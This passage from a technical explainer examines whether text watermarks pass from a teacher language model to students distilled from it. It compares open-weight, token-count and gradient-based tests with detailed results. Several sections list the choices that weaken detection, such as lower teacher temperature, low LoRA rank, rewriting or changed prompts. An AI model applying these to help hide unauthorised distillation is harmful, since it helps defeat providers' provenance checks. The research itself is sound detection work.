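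The unsupervised result matters more for catching a developer who has hidden the source of the data. It shows that the bias carries over to text the student was not trained on. The new instructions contain many of the same two-token windows as the training set, and the student is still biased towards the green tokens after them.

Most real cases would fall between the two settings, with the provider holding many outputs and the student having used only a few of them. To imitate this, Sander and colleagues kept the watermarked share at 5% and mixed the student's marked training texts with new text from the teacher.

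| Degree of supervision d | Average log₁₀ of the p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 ± 1.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 ± 0.9 |
| 5% | −16.0 ± 2.6 |
| 10% | below −30 |

When d, the share of the scored text that the student trained on, is 0.1%, the result is about as strong as with no records. At 10% the evidence is overwhelming, even though nine-tenths of the scored text is new to the student. Membership inference, which looks for texts that a model predicts unusually well, stopped working in the paper's comparison when d fell below about 2%.

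The table averages the logarithms of the p-values, so −5.8 represents a typical result, not a single p-value of 10⁻⁵·⁸. The spreads come from repeating the test on different batches of text. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one student for each training set, so the spreads don't include variation between students. They caution that 5% is not a general threshold, because the result depends on the watermark and the fine-tuning method.

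The watermark had no clear effect on how well the students performed. The table shows their percentage scores on two sets of factual questions (Natural Questions and TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU).

| Watermarked share | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 before fine-tuning | 3.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 28.4 |
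| 0% | 5.0 | 33.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 33.6 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 35.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% | 5.6 | 36.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 31.0 |

The fully marked student scored lower than the unmarked one on HumanEval and MMLU, but higher on the two sets of factual questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from 12.8% to 9.8% is five problems. On MMLU, the students with shares of 5% and 50% outscored the unmarked student. With only one student per share, the experiment could have missed a small loss in performance, but these scores would give a developer no obvious sign that the training data carried a watermark.

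### How small the effect is

A p-value of 10⁻⁵ sounds like a strong effect, but here it reflects a slight bias measured over a large number of predictions. With 225,000 predictions and γ = 0.25, an innocent student should produce 225,000 × 0.25 = 56,250 green tokens. The standard deviation is

√(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 205.4.

A p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a green count 4.265 standard deviations above the expected count. One standard deviation is 205.4 tokens, so the student needs only about 876 more green tokens than expected. That raises the green share from 25% to about 25.4%, or one extra green prediction in every 257.

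No reader could notice this. With 22,500 predictions, the same green share would give a p-value of about 0.09. For a given bias, the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of predictions, so a test needs four times as many predictions to detect a bias half as large.

The bias is larger when the whole training set is marked. In a separate unsupervised test of the student trained on fully marked data, Sander and colleagues scored only 10,000 predictions and got an average p-value of about 10⁻³². This implies that roughly 30% of the predictions were green, so most were still red.

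The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much records help. If the test with 10% supervision also used 225,000 predictions, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ would need about 2,350 extra green tokens. Judging by the result at 0.1%, perhaps 860 of them would come from the new text. The other 1,500 or so would have to come from the 22,500 predictions on the student's own training texts, so the green share there would be about 32%. A student is therefore much more biased on its training text than on new text with similar windows.

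### A test on exam questions

A publisher of test questions is in the supervised setting, since it holds the text that a model should not have trained on. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used the open-weight test to detect whether a model had trained on such questions. They had a Llama 3 model rephrase three sets of exam questions with a green-list watermark, using a different key for each set. They then trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, inserting the questions at intervals.

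The three sets contain about 500,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the training data. When exposure raised a model's accuracy on one set, ARC-Easy, by 5%, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻³. For models that had not seen the questions, the p-value was near 0.5. The test can therefore detect a mark learned during initial training as well as during fine-tuning, at least when the model sees the marked text repeatedly and the auditor has that exact text.

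### Distillation from reasoning traces

In the TextSeal experiment, Sander and colleagues applied the open-weight test to students trained on mathematical reasoning traces. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The researchers chose 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not yet solve, so that the traces would teach it something new.

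The teacher wrote solutions to all 5,000 problems four times, once without a watermark and once each with Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text (with ten tournament rounds) and TextSeal. The researchers kept only solutions that had complete reasoning, did not loop, and gave a final answer that was in the required form and matched the reference solution. This filtering removed the most solutions from the Gumbel-max set, because Gumbel-max made the teacher repeat itself more often.

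They fine-tuned a separate student on each set for three passes using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The test used each student's own training traces, which contained roughly 5 to 8 million tokens per watermark. After de-duplication, 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions remained.

The table shows the p-values from the paper's summary and the students' accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The last two columns show results from two repeats of the training, the first with 1,991 traces per student and the second with about 15.1 million characters of traces per student.

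| Student's training traces | Traces kept | p-value | GSM8K, all traces | GSM8K, equal number of traces | GSM8K, equal amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 64.5% | – | – |
| No watermark | 2,400 | not given | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |

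The summary gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, but the same paper reports 10⁻⁸⁴ (unweighted) and 10⁻¹¹⁰ (weighted by entropy) for what appears to be the same test. All three values are far below any reasonable threshold, so any of them supports the conclusion that the mark transferred. But the exact strength of the mark and the size of TextSeal's lead over the other schemes remain uncertain.

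TextSeal's student had more training text than the Gumbel-max student, which helps to explain that lead. In the repeated training runs, every student received the same amount of text and the lead disappeared. All three marks remained clearly detectable.

The bias per prediction is again small. With 1.4 million predictions, an average Gumbel-max score of about 1.009 is enough to give a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁵. A student that was not trained on watermarked text would average about 1.

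By the summary's figures, this evidence is weaker than the supervised test gave for Llama, where the test reached a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ with a tenth as much text and a 1% watermarked share. Several differences could explain the gap. Mathematical reasoning leaves the watermark fewer words to choose between, a three-token window repeats less often than a two-token one, and LoRA changes the student less than full fine-tuning does.

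All the students scored more than ten percentage points above the original model, and the watermarks did not noticeably reduce the gain. The smaller differences between students are hard to interpret. The student trained on unmarked traces scored 75.5% with 2,400 traces and 78.8% with only 1,991, so training runs can evidently differ by about three points. That difference is nearly as large as TextSeal's 4.4-point lead over the unmarked student in the first comparison.

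The unmarked student is also the natural check for false alarms, but the summary gives no p-value for it. The researchers chose their keys by testing them on unmarked text, and the proposition covers this kind of watermark, but a result for an unmarked student on the same marked traces would have been more direct evidence that the test works.

The TextSeal test is an extreme case of the supervised setting, because the student had trained on every trace the auditor scored. Chang and colleagues, who later used the same teacher and base student, call a test on the student's own distillation traces "an idealized read". A provider could come close to these conditions only by keeping customers' outputs, identifying the account that collected the traces, and getting access to the student's predictions. The Llama experiment is better evidence of what an auditor without such records could find, but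 it used shorter texts, a two-token window and a watermark that was not distortion-free.

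## Testing a student that can only be queried

Most commercial models return only text, so an auditor usually has to look for an inherited watermark in the student's replies. In 2024, Sander and colleagues designed a black-box test alongside their open-weight one. It counts how often the replies contain tokens that the watermark favours. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published a test that instead compares the replies with teacher text written under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, which are random keys the provider has never used.

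### Why replies carry less evidence than predictions

An auditor with access to the student's weights can choose which windows to test, but one with only black-box access has to use the windows in text the student generates. Many of those windows never appeared in the student's watermarked training text, so the tokens that follow them add noise to the count but no evidence.

A reply also reveals less about each position. Suppose an unmarked student would give a green token a probability of 49% and a red one 51%, and training on marked text changes these to 52% and 48%. The student's top prediction switches from red to green, which the open-weight test counts as a full point. In the student's replies, the green token's frequency only rises from 49% to 52%.

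Sander and colleagues compared the two kinds of access on a student with a watermarked share of 10%, without using any records of its training data. With 250,000 tokens, the typical p-value was 10⁻¹² from predictions and 10⁻³ from replies. A separate run with 1.5 million tokens of replies gave a typical p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. If the evidence had kept growing with the square root of the amount of text, the p-value would have been about 10⁻¹⁴. De-duplication probably explains much of the shortfall, because the more a student writes, the more often it repeats combinations of window and token that the test has already counted.

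Replies can still be strong evidence in favourable conditions, as in the experiment by Pan, Liu and colleagues, where all of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked text from the teacher.

### Counting favoured tokens in the replies

The test that Sander and colleagues designed concentrates on the windows where the student could have learned something:

1. The auditor sends the student roughly 10,000 prompts of the kind it probably trained on and collects about 1.5 million tokens of answers.
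2. The auditor lists the windows that the marked training data probably contained. In the supervised setting, these are all the windows in the teacher outputs on record. In the unsupervised setting, the teacher writes 100,000 new marked instruction pairs, and the auditor lists the windows in those.
3. The auditor drops every token whose window is missing from the list or appears in the prompt, and counts each combination of window and token once. This leaves about 600,000 tokens.
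4. The auditor scores the remaining tokens with the key and calculates a p-value, as for any other text.

A made-up example shows why discarding most of the text can help. Suppose a student writes 10,000 tokens, of which 2,500 follow windows from its marked training data, and 29% of those 2,500 are green instead of the usual 25%. Over the whole text, the green share is 26%, which is 2.3 standard deviations above chance. Among those 2,500 tokens alone, the green share is 4.6 standard deviations above chance.

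As in the open-weight test, excluding windows that are already in the student's input prevents false alarms caused by copying. With these exclusions, the p-values for a student trained on unmarked text averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.30, reasonably close to the ideal values of 0.5 and 0.29.

The table compares the results with those of the open-weight test. All of these students learned from the two-token green-list watermark described earlier.

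| Auditor's records | Watermarked share | Open-weight p-value | Black-box p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unsupervised | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁵ |
| Unsupervised | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻⁵ |

The supervised result at 1% used only about 75,000 tokens, because the auditor asked the student the questions from the marked part of the student's training data, and there were about 1,000 of them. A student is likely to answer such questions in much the same words as the teacher, including the green tokens. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ without the list of windows and about 10⁻¹² with it.

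The choice of questions seems to matter more than the choice of windows. Sander and colleagues tested a student with a 10% watermarked share on 1.5 million tokens of answers to unmarked prompts. The typical p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁵ without a list, 6 × 10⁻⁶ with a list from new teacher text, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a list from the training records. This student had ten times the watermarked share and wrote twenty times as much text as the student asked the training questions, yet the evidence was far weaker. The list helped more in runs with weaker evidence. The weakest of ten runs gave a p-value of 0.013 without a list and 0.0002 with the list from the training records.

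The test soon fails as the windows get longer. In another experiment, the researchers trained students entirely on watermarked continuations of Wikipedia articles and scored 30,000 tokens of each student's text.

| Scheme | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.04 |
| Gumbel-max | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.002 |

These are typical p-values, converted from average logarithms. Evidence of the watermark was about equally strong in the teachers' own text at every window length, so the decline comes from the step between teacher and student. Google DeepMind's main experiments with SynthID-Text used a window of four tokens. At that length, little of the mark was visible here even when the watermarked share was 100%.

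A watermark can also encode a message, such as a customer's account number. Sander and colleagues hid messages of 8, 16 or 32 bits in a teacher's text and tried to read them back from the replies of students trained on it. They recovered more of the bits correctly when a larger share of the training data was watermarked and when the message was shorter. In principle, a provider could use this to find out which account had collected the training data.

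### From replies to gradients

Chang and colleagues call their test WM-Basin, after the region of weight space in which they found marked students. A black-box auditor cannot see a student's weights, so the test uses a small public model, the probe, as a measuring instrument. For a prompt x and an answer y, the auditor calculates the gradient

g(x, y) = ∇ ln P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability the probe gives to the whole answer. The gradient is a list with one entry for each of the probe's adjustable weights, showing how fast ln P would rise if that weight increased. Taken together, the entries give the direction in which training would move the probe to make this answer more likely. The auditor only calculates this direction and leaves the probe unchanged.

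An inherited watermark affects the direction in which the student's replies push the probe. If a key favours "small" after "a very" and the student has learned this, its replies push the probe towards "small" in that context. Teacher text written under the same key has the same effect, while text written under another key pushes the probe towards other words.

Each single push is tiny, so the auditor averages over many answers:

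- Δ is the average gradient of the student's answers.
- Δ₀ is the average gradient of teacher answers written under the real key.
- Δ₁ to Δ₉₉₉ are the same average for each of the 999 decoy keys.

In the main experiments, the student answered 1,900 mathematics problems that were not in its training data, and the auditor used the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens. The teacher answered 512 other problems under each of the 1,000 keys. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers shrank every gradient to 8,192 numbers with the same random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

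The probe was a copy of Qwen2.5-3B with a small set of added LoRA weights, which the researchers trained briefly on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher and then froze. In one comparison at k = 3 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the test caught 89% of students with the trained LoRA weights and 33% with random ones. Llama probes worked nearly as well on Qwen students as Qwen probes did, so the probe need not belong to the student's model family.

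### Removing what all models share

Two sets of answers to mathematics problems push the probe in similar directions regardless of the watermark key, because both contain mathematical language and step-by-step reasoning. This shared effect is much larger than the watermark's and tends to hide it.

Suppose gradients had only two entries, the first reflecting the task and the second the watermark. The student's average gradient is (10, 1), the real key's is (10, 2) and a decoy's is (10, −1). The student's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the real key and 0.980 with the decoy, so the two keys match the student almost equally well. Without the first entry, the similarities are 1 and −1.

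Real gradients do not separate so neatly, so the auditor has to estimate the common part. Chang and colleagues collected answers from 43 public models that had not been trained on the watermarked text, each at three temperatures, and calculated their gradients on the probe. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of data varies most, and took the top 100 directions. If the columns of a matrix U hold these directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, then

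Δ̃ = Δ − UUᵀΔ

is what remains of Δ after removing everything that lies along them. The auditor applies this formula to the student's gradient and to the gradient for each key. At k = 1 and a threshold of 5%, removing the common directions raised the share of students caught from 70% to 92%.

The last step scores each key j by the cosine of the angle between its remainder and the student's:

S_j = ⟨Δ̃, Δ̃_j⟩ / (‖Δ̃‖ ‖Δ̃_j‖).

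The p-value depends only on where the real key ranks:

p = (1 + the number of decoys with S_j ≥ S₀) / 1000.

If 11 decoys score at least as high as the real key, p is 12/1000, or 0.012.

### Why the rank is a valid p-value

The same generator produced the real key and the 999 decoys, and the auditor treats them all the same way. If the student's training did not depend on the real key, that key is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first and a 1 in 100 chance of ranking in the top ten. Ties count against the real key, so they cannot cause extra false alarms.

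The "1 +" in the formula counts the real key, so p cannot fall below 1/1000, however closely the student matches the key. Testing at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would require 99,999 decoys. Preparing each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so preparing all the decoys would take about 45,000 processor-hours.

In exchange, the argument requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed or whether tokens are independent. A token count must ignore repeated combinations to keep its p-value valid, but the gradient test can use every repetition, since repetition affects the real key and the decoys alike. This may explain much of its advantage. When Chang and colleagues gave both tests increasing amounts of text from the same students, the gradient test kept improving, while the token count did best within the first half-million tokens and then got worse. They attribute the decline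 to de-duplication, which limits how much signal the count can collect while the number of scored tokens keeps growing.

As with token counts, the guarantee holds on average over random keys, and a particular key may give more false positives than the nominal rate. The researchers checked this by treating each of the 1,000 keys as the real one and testing it on 129 sets of answers from the public models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of the sets, but one key in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the window length.

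Some of this spread is chance, since each key had only 129 trials. Even if every key were sound, the worst of 1,000 would be expected to reach about 13.5%. The 129 sets also came from only 43 models, so they are less informative than sets from 129 separate models would be. Still, the worst keys reached nearly twice the expected 13.5%. A provider would need to test its own key on many innocent models before relying on the nominal rate.

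### The test on 24 student architectures

Chang and colleagues started with 24 existing models, which had 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. For each window length, they trained 50 students from each model, or 1,200 in total. Each student learned from 1,900 reasoning traces that carried the TextSeal watermark and came from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used in the TextSeal experiments. The researchers ran both black-box tests on the same replies. The table shows the percentage of students detected at three false-positive rates.

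| Window | Gradient test: 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Token count: 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 92 | 86 | 79 | 71 | 52 | 29 |
| k = 2 | 86 | 78 | 66 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| k = 3 | 80 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 7 | 1.3 |

At the 0.1% rate, the gradient test flags a student only if the real key ranks first out of 1,000. It flagged 79% of students at k = 1 and 45% at k = 3, while the token count flagged 29% and 1.3%.

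The conditions suited both tests. All the training traces carried the watermark, and the auditor used the same kind of problems and the same system prompt as the training data. The headline figures for the token count don't include the entropy weighting that Sander and colleagues used in their open-weight test of TextSeal. On one type of student, the weighting raised detection at k = 1 and the 0.1% rate from 28% to 60%, so the gap between the tests at short windows is smaller than in the headline figures. At k = 3, detection stayed at 2% with the weighting, compared with 84% for the gradient test.

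Chang and colleagues argue that the gradient test does better because it doesn't need exact windows to recur. The test still lost power as the window grew. Their comparison changes both the score and the method of converting it to a p-value, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Ranking a token count against decoys, with repetitions left in, would help separate the two effects.

### Students that the gradient test misses

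Detection varied greatly between architectures. The table shows some of the students, their accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems at k = 1, and the percentage detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Student | GSM8K accuracy | Gradient test, k = 1 | Token count, k = 1 | Gradient test, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 89.6% | 100 | 2 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 88.6% | 74 | 5 | 24 |
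| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.1% | 100 | 42 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 36.0% | 98 | 16 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Base | 10.8% | 7 | 88 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B-Base | 1.8% | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 1.5% | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Chang and colleagues say the gradient test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task. They conclude that a developer could evade the test only by giving up the ability that made distillation worthwhile. The smallest students fit this explanation, since they could solve hardly any problems after training.

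Qwen3-8B-Base does not fit this pattern well. It was among the most accurate students, yet the test detected only 24% of its copies at k = 3, compared with 44% for a Llama student less than half as accurate. Accuracy after training does not measure how much a student learned from the teacher, and an eight-billion-parameter model may have been able to solve many of the problems already. But the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored about as well and was much easier to detect, so prior ability alone cannot explain the difference.

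The gradient test was also weak on the Gemma students, which are built on small models from Google. At k = 1, it caught 7% of the Gemma-2 students, while the token count caught 88%, its highest rate for any architecture. These students had clearly inherited the watermark, even though they had learned little mathematics. The difference between Gemma's tokenizer and the Qwen probe's is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses, because a Gemma probe still detected every Qwen student at k = 1.

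The token count also did better than the gradient test when the auditor asked students trained on mathematics to write code. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 50% of them at k = 1 and 31% at k = 2, while the gradient test detected 12% and 5%. Both were close to chance at k = 3. An auditor who suspects a short window therefore has good reason to run both tests, with a stricter threshold because the second test adds another chance of a false alarm.

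### Other teachers and watermarks

For the remaining comparisons, Chang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B students. They first replaced the teacher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, Alibaba's QwQ-32B or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the TextSeal watermark and a window of three tokens.

| Teacher | Gradient test: 5% | 0.1% | Token count: 5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | 100 | 88 | 23 | 1 |
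| gpt-oss-120B | 96 | 30 | 18 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 99 | 91 | 88 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 93 | 64 |

The token count depends heavily on the teacher. The researchers attribute this to how repetitive the students' text is. About 92% of the two-word sequences in text from the Llama teacher's students were repeats, compared with 65% for gpt-oss's students. Poor learning cannot explain the weak results for gpt-oss, because its students gained nearly 29 percentage points on GSM8K.

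The paper's description of the gradient test as robust across teachers is true at the 5% rate, but at 0.1% detection ranged from 30% to 100%. The comparison with the DeepSeek teacher is also uneven, because students of the other three teachers trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, which gave them more opportunity to learn the watermark.

The researchers then returned to the DeepSeek teacher and changed the watermark. The table shows detection at a 1% false-positive rate, with 50 students for each scheme and window length.

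| Scheme | Gradient test, k = 1 | Token count, k = 1 (plain / weighted) | Gradient test, k = 3 | Token count, k = 3 (plain / weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 100 | 44 / 88 | 98 | 8 / 24 |
| Gumbel-max | 100 | 44 / 88 | 100 | 10 / 18 |
| SynthID-Text | 100 | 38 / 68 | 96 | 8 / 22 |
| Green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2) | 100 | 26 / 46 | 68 | 2 / 10 |

All four watermarks passed to the students. The green list was the hardest to detect with the token count at both window lengths, and with the gradient test at k = 3, although it is the only one of the four that is not distortion-free. A larger boost δ would have made that watermark stronger, so the experiment doesn't show that green lists transfer less well in general.

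### What each test costs

The access an auditor has largely decides which test is possible.

| | Open-weight test | Token count | Gradient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student must reveal | Next-token predictions | Replies | Replies |
| What the auditor needs from the teacher | Marked text | Marked text for the list of windows | 512 answers under each of 1,000 keys, and some unmarked answers |
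| Preparation | None beyond the marked text | A list of windows | About 450 processor-hours |
| Work per student | About 2 hours on one processor for a million tokens | Collecting replies, then under half an hour without a graphics processor | Collecting replies, then about 1.6 processor-hours |
| Smallest possible p-value | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 1/1000 |

Preparing the gradient test takes a lot of work, but the auditor can reuse the preparation for every student suspected of copying the same teacher. A new teacher, key or watermark setting requires new reference answers. Both black-box tests need a similar number of replies from the student, and collecting them may be harder than the preparation if the student's owner limits or blocks queries. Sander and colleagues took about five hours on one processor to collect 1.5 million tokens from their seven-billion-parameter student.

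To run the token count, the auditor must know the key and how the watermark scores a token. The gradient test needs only the teacher's answers, sorted by key. A provider could therefore give an outside auditor 1,000 numbered batches of text without revealing any key or even the type of watermark. The provider would have to commit in advance to which batch came from the real key, since otherwise it could name whichever batch ranked first.

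## What strengthens, weakens or hides the inherited mark

The provider affects how strongly a student inherits a watermark by setting the watermark window. The student's developer affects it by deciding how much of the teacher's text to use, how to train on it and what to do with the model afterwards. Some of these choices change how much of the watermark the student learns, while others leave a bias in the weights but make that bias hard to find in the student's replies.

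### Window length

A longer window leaves a weaker mark in a student's text. In the 2024 experiment with Wikipedia articles, Sander and colleagues found that the typical p-value for the green-list scheme rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window (k = 1) to 0.04 with a four-token window (k = 4). If a quarter of the vocabulary was green, as in their main experiment, the results imply that about 28.5% of the students' tokens were green at k = 1, 26.6% at k = 2 and 25.4% at k = 4. The excess over 25% at k = 4 was then about an eighth as large as at k = 1.

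In a 2025 study of exam questions, Sander and colleagues found the reverse. They tested one-billion-parameter models whose training data repeated a set of watermarked questions 16 times. Half of the vocabulary was green.

| Window | Green share of predictions | Predictions scored | log₁₀ of the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 53% | 5,000 | −6.1 |
| k = 1 | 53% | 28,000 | −25.9 |
| k = 2 | 53% | 47,000 | −38.7 |

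The bias was the same size at every window length, so the difference comes from the number of predictions. After de-duplication, a longer window leaves more distinct combinations of window and token to score. At k = 0, each combination is a single token, so only 5,000 were left to score.

The two results are compatible. The Wikipedia students wrote new text, in which short windows from the training text reappear more often than long ones. The exam models had been trained repeatedly on the same text that the auditor scored, so they had seen every window in it, whatever its length. A provider who expects to test replies therefore has reason to choose a short window, while one who expects to have the training text and read the student's predictions can use a longer one.

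### How closely the student fits the text

In 2024, Sander and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning. They trained students entirely on watermarked instruction pairs and ran the open-weight test on 10,000 predictions, using new text from the teacher. The last column below estimates the green share implied by each p-value. A student not trained on watermarked text would have a green share of 25%.

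| Fine-tuning | Average log₁₀ of the p-value | Implied green share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵ (the default) | −32.4 | 30.3% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −49.6 | 31.6% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | −58.0 | 32.2% |
| One pass through the data | −20.8 | 29.2% |
| Two passes | −29.2 | 30.0% |
| Four passes | −34.8 | 30.5% |
| Q-LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | −11.0 | 27.9% |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Raising it tenfold nearly doubled the exponent of the p-value but increased the share of green tokens by only about two percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first pass through the data.

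Q-LoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model, had a larger effect, removing nearly half of the excess green tokens. Sander and colleagues conclude that the mark is easier to detect when a student fits its training data more closely.

Model size made little difference. The average log₁₀ p-value was −33.2 for a student with 13 billion parameters and −32.4 for one with 7 billion. For teachers with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters, it was −32.4, −31.1 and −31.7, respectively.

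LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices. The width of the narrow side, called the rank r, limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 128,000 at rank 16 and about 4.1 million at rank 512.

Chang and colleagues trained 50 students at each of several ranks, using a three-token window. At a 1% false-positive rate, the gradient test detected 16% of the students at rank 16 and 100% at rank 512. A small rank may leave too little room for the many separate associations that make up the mark. The number of passes mattered less, as in the earlier study, and the test detected 78% after a single pass.

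The main experiments all used rank 512, so their high detection rates apply to a student with a lot of capacity to learn the mark. A developer who trained at rank 16 to save memory would usually have escaped detection.

### The teacher's sampling temperature

A lower temperature leaves the watermark fewer choices to influence. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 80% and 20% become about 94% and 6%, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats. The text therefore carries a weaker watermark for the student to learn.

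Chang and colleagues had the teacher write its reasoning traces at three temperatures and trained up to 100 students on each set. The table shows the percentage detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Teacher's temperature | Gradient test, k = 1 | Token count, k = 1 | Gradient test, k = 3 | Token count, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 43 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 16 | 93 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7 | 51 | 2 |

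Chang and colleagues describe lowering the temperature as an easy way to evade the token count but not the gradient test. That holds for a one-token window, but with a three-token window and the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the lower temperature cut the gradient test's detection rate from 88% to 22%. Part of this loss may be avoidable, because the auditor's reference answers all came from a teacher at a temperature of 1.0. An auditor who suspected a lower temperature could prepare matching references, although Chang and colleagues did not try this.

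The temperature here is the teacher's. Lowering the student's own temperature has the opposite effect, as Gu and colleagues found.

Some teachers produce low-entropy text at any ordinary temperature. Sander and colleagues note in the TextSeal paper that reinforcement learning has already reduced the entropy of modern reasoning models. These models' outputs may therefore carry a weaker watermark than the same amount of ordinary chat.

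Rewriting the teacher's text before training can also sharply reduce detection, as Pan, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025.

### Matching the test to the training data

An auditor has to guess what the student learned from the teacher, and a wrong guess can hide a strong mark. Sander and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a student trained on watermarked English text. They prompted it with the openings of Wikipedia articles in five languages and scored 250,000 tokens of its replies in each language. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English. In the other four languages it ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008, probably because text in those languages shares few token windows with English text.

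They suggest testing several kinds of text and combining the p-values with Fisher's method. For m independent tests, this method calculates

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. One strong result survives the combination. Suppose an auditor tests five languages and gets p-values of 10⁻¹⁰ in one and 0.5 in each of the others. The combined p-value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the auditor loses some evidence but still has plenty.

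The gradient test is less suited to this approach because its p-value cannot fall below 0.001 with 999 decoy keys. Combining 0.001 with four p-values of 0.5 gives a p-value of only 0.036. An auditor searching many subjects this way would need many more decoys.

Chang and colleagues examined how the match between training and audit subjects affects their own test. They used five kinds of prompt to audit 100 students trained on problems from OpenR1-Math, and rebuilt both black-box tests for each new subject. The table shows the percentage of students detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

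| Prompts used in the audit | Gradient test, k = 1 | Token count, k = 1 | Gradient test, k = 3 | Token count, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenR1-Math problems | 100 | 76 | 95 | 26 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 91 | 74 | 65 | 24 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 29 | 35 | 22 | 7 |
| Programming | 12 | 50 | 8 | 7 |
| General chat | 11 | 22 | 4 | 13 |

Testing students on the subject they trained on does not ensure that the watermark is detected. On GSM8K, which is also mathematics, the gradient test detected only 29% of the students at k = 1, compared with 91% on competition problems. GSM8K's school problems are easier and need shorter solutions, so the students' answers may have had less in common with the long traces they trained on.

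The system prompt can also affect detection. All five audits replaced the one used in training, which told the student to act as a mathematics teacher. Developers normally keep such prompts private. Chang and colleagues say that a new system prompt does not by itself prevent detection, and at the 5% rate detection fell only slightly on OpenR1-Math. But at the 0.1% rate with a three-token window, the gradient test detected 45% of the students with the new prompt, compared with 88% in the experiments that used the original one.

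### How much of the training data must be watermarked

Published results seem to conflict on how much of a student's training data must be watermarked for the mark to be detectable. In 2024, Sander and colleagues detected the mark in a student's predictions with a share of 5%, and in its replies with 10%. Chang and colleagues tested different shares in 2026, and their gradient test did no better than chance at 10% or below. It caught more than 90% of students, at a 1% false-positive rate, only when the share reached 75%. The token count never caught more than 2%, even when all the traces were watermarked.

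The conditions were very different:

| | 2024, predictions | 2024, replies | 2026, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient share | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| Watermark | Green list, δ = 3, k = 2 | Green list, δ = 3, k = 2 | TextSeal, k = 3 |
| Training set | 100,000 instruction pairs | 100,000 instruction pairs | 1,900 reasoning traces |
| Fine-tuning | All weights | All weights | LoRA, rank 512 |
| Measure of success | p-value below 10⁻⁵ for one student | p-value below 10⁻⁵ for one student | More than 90% of 50 students flagged at a 1% false-positive rate |

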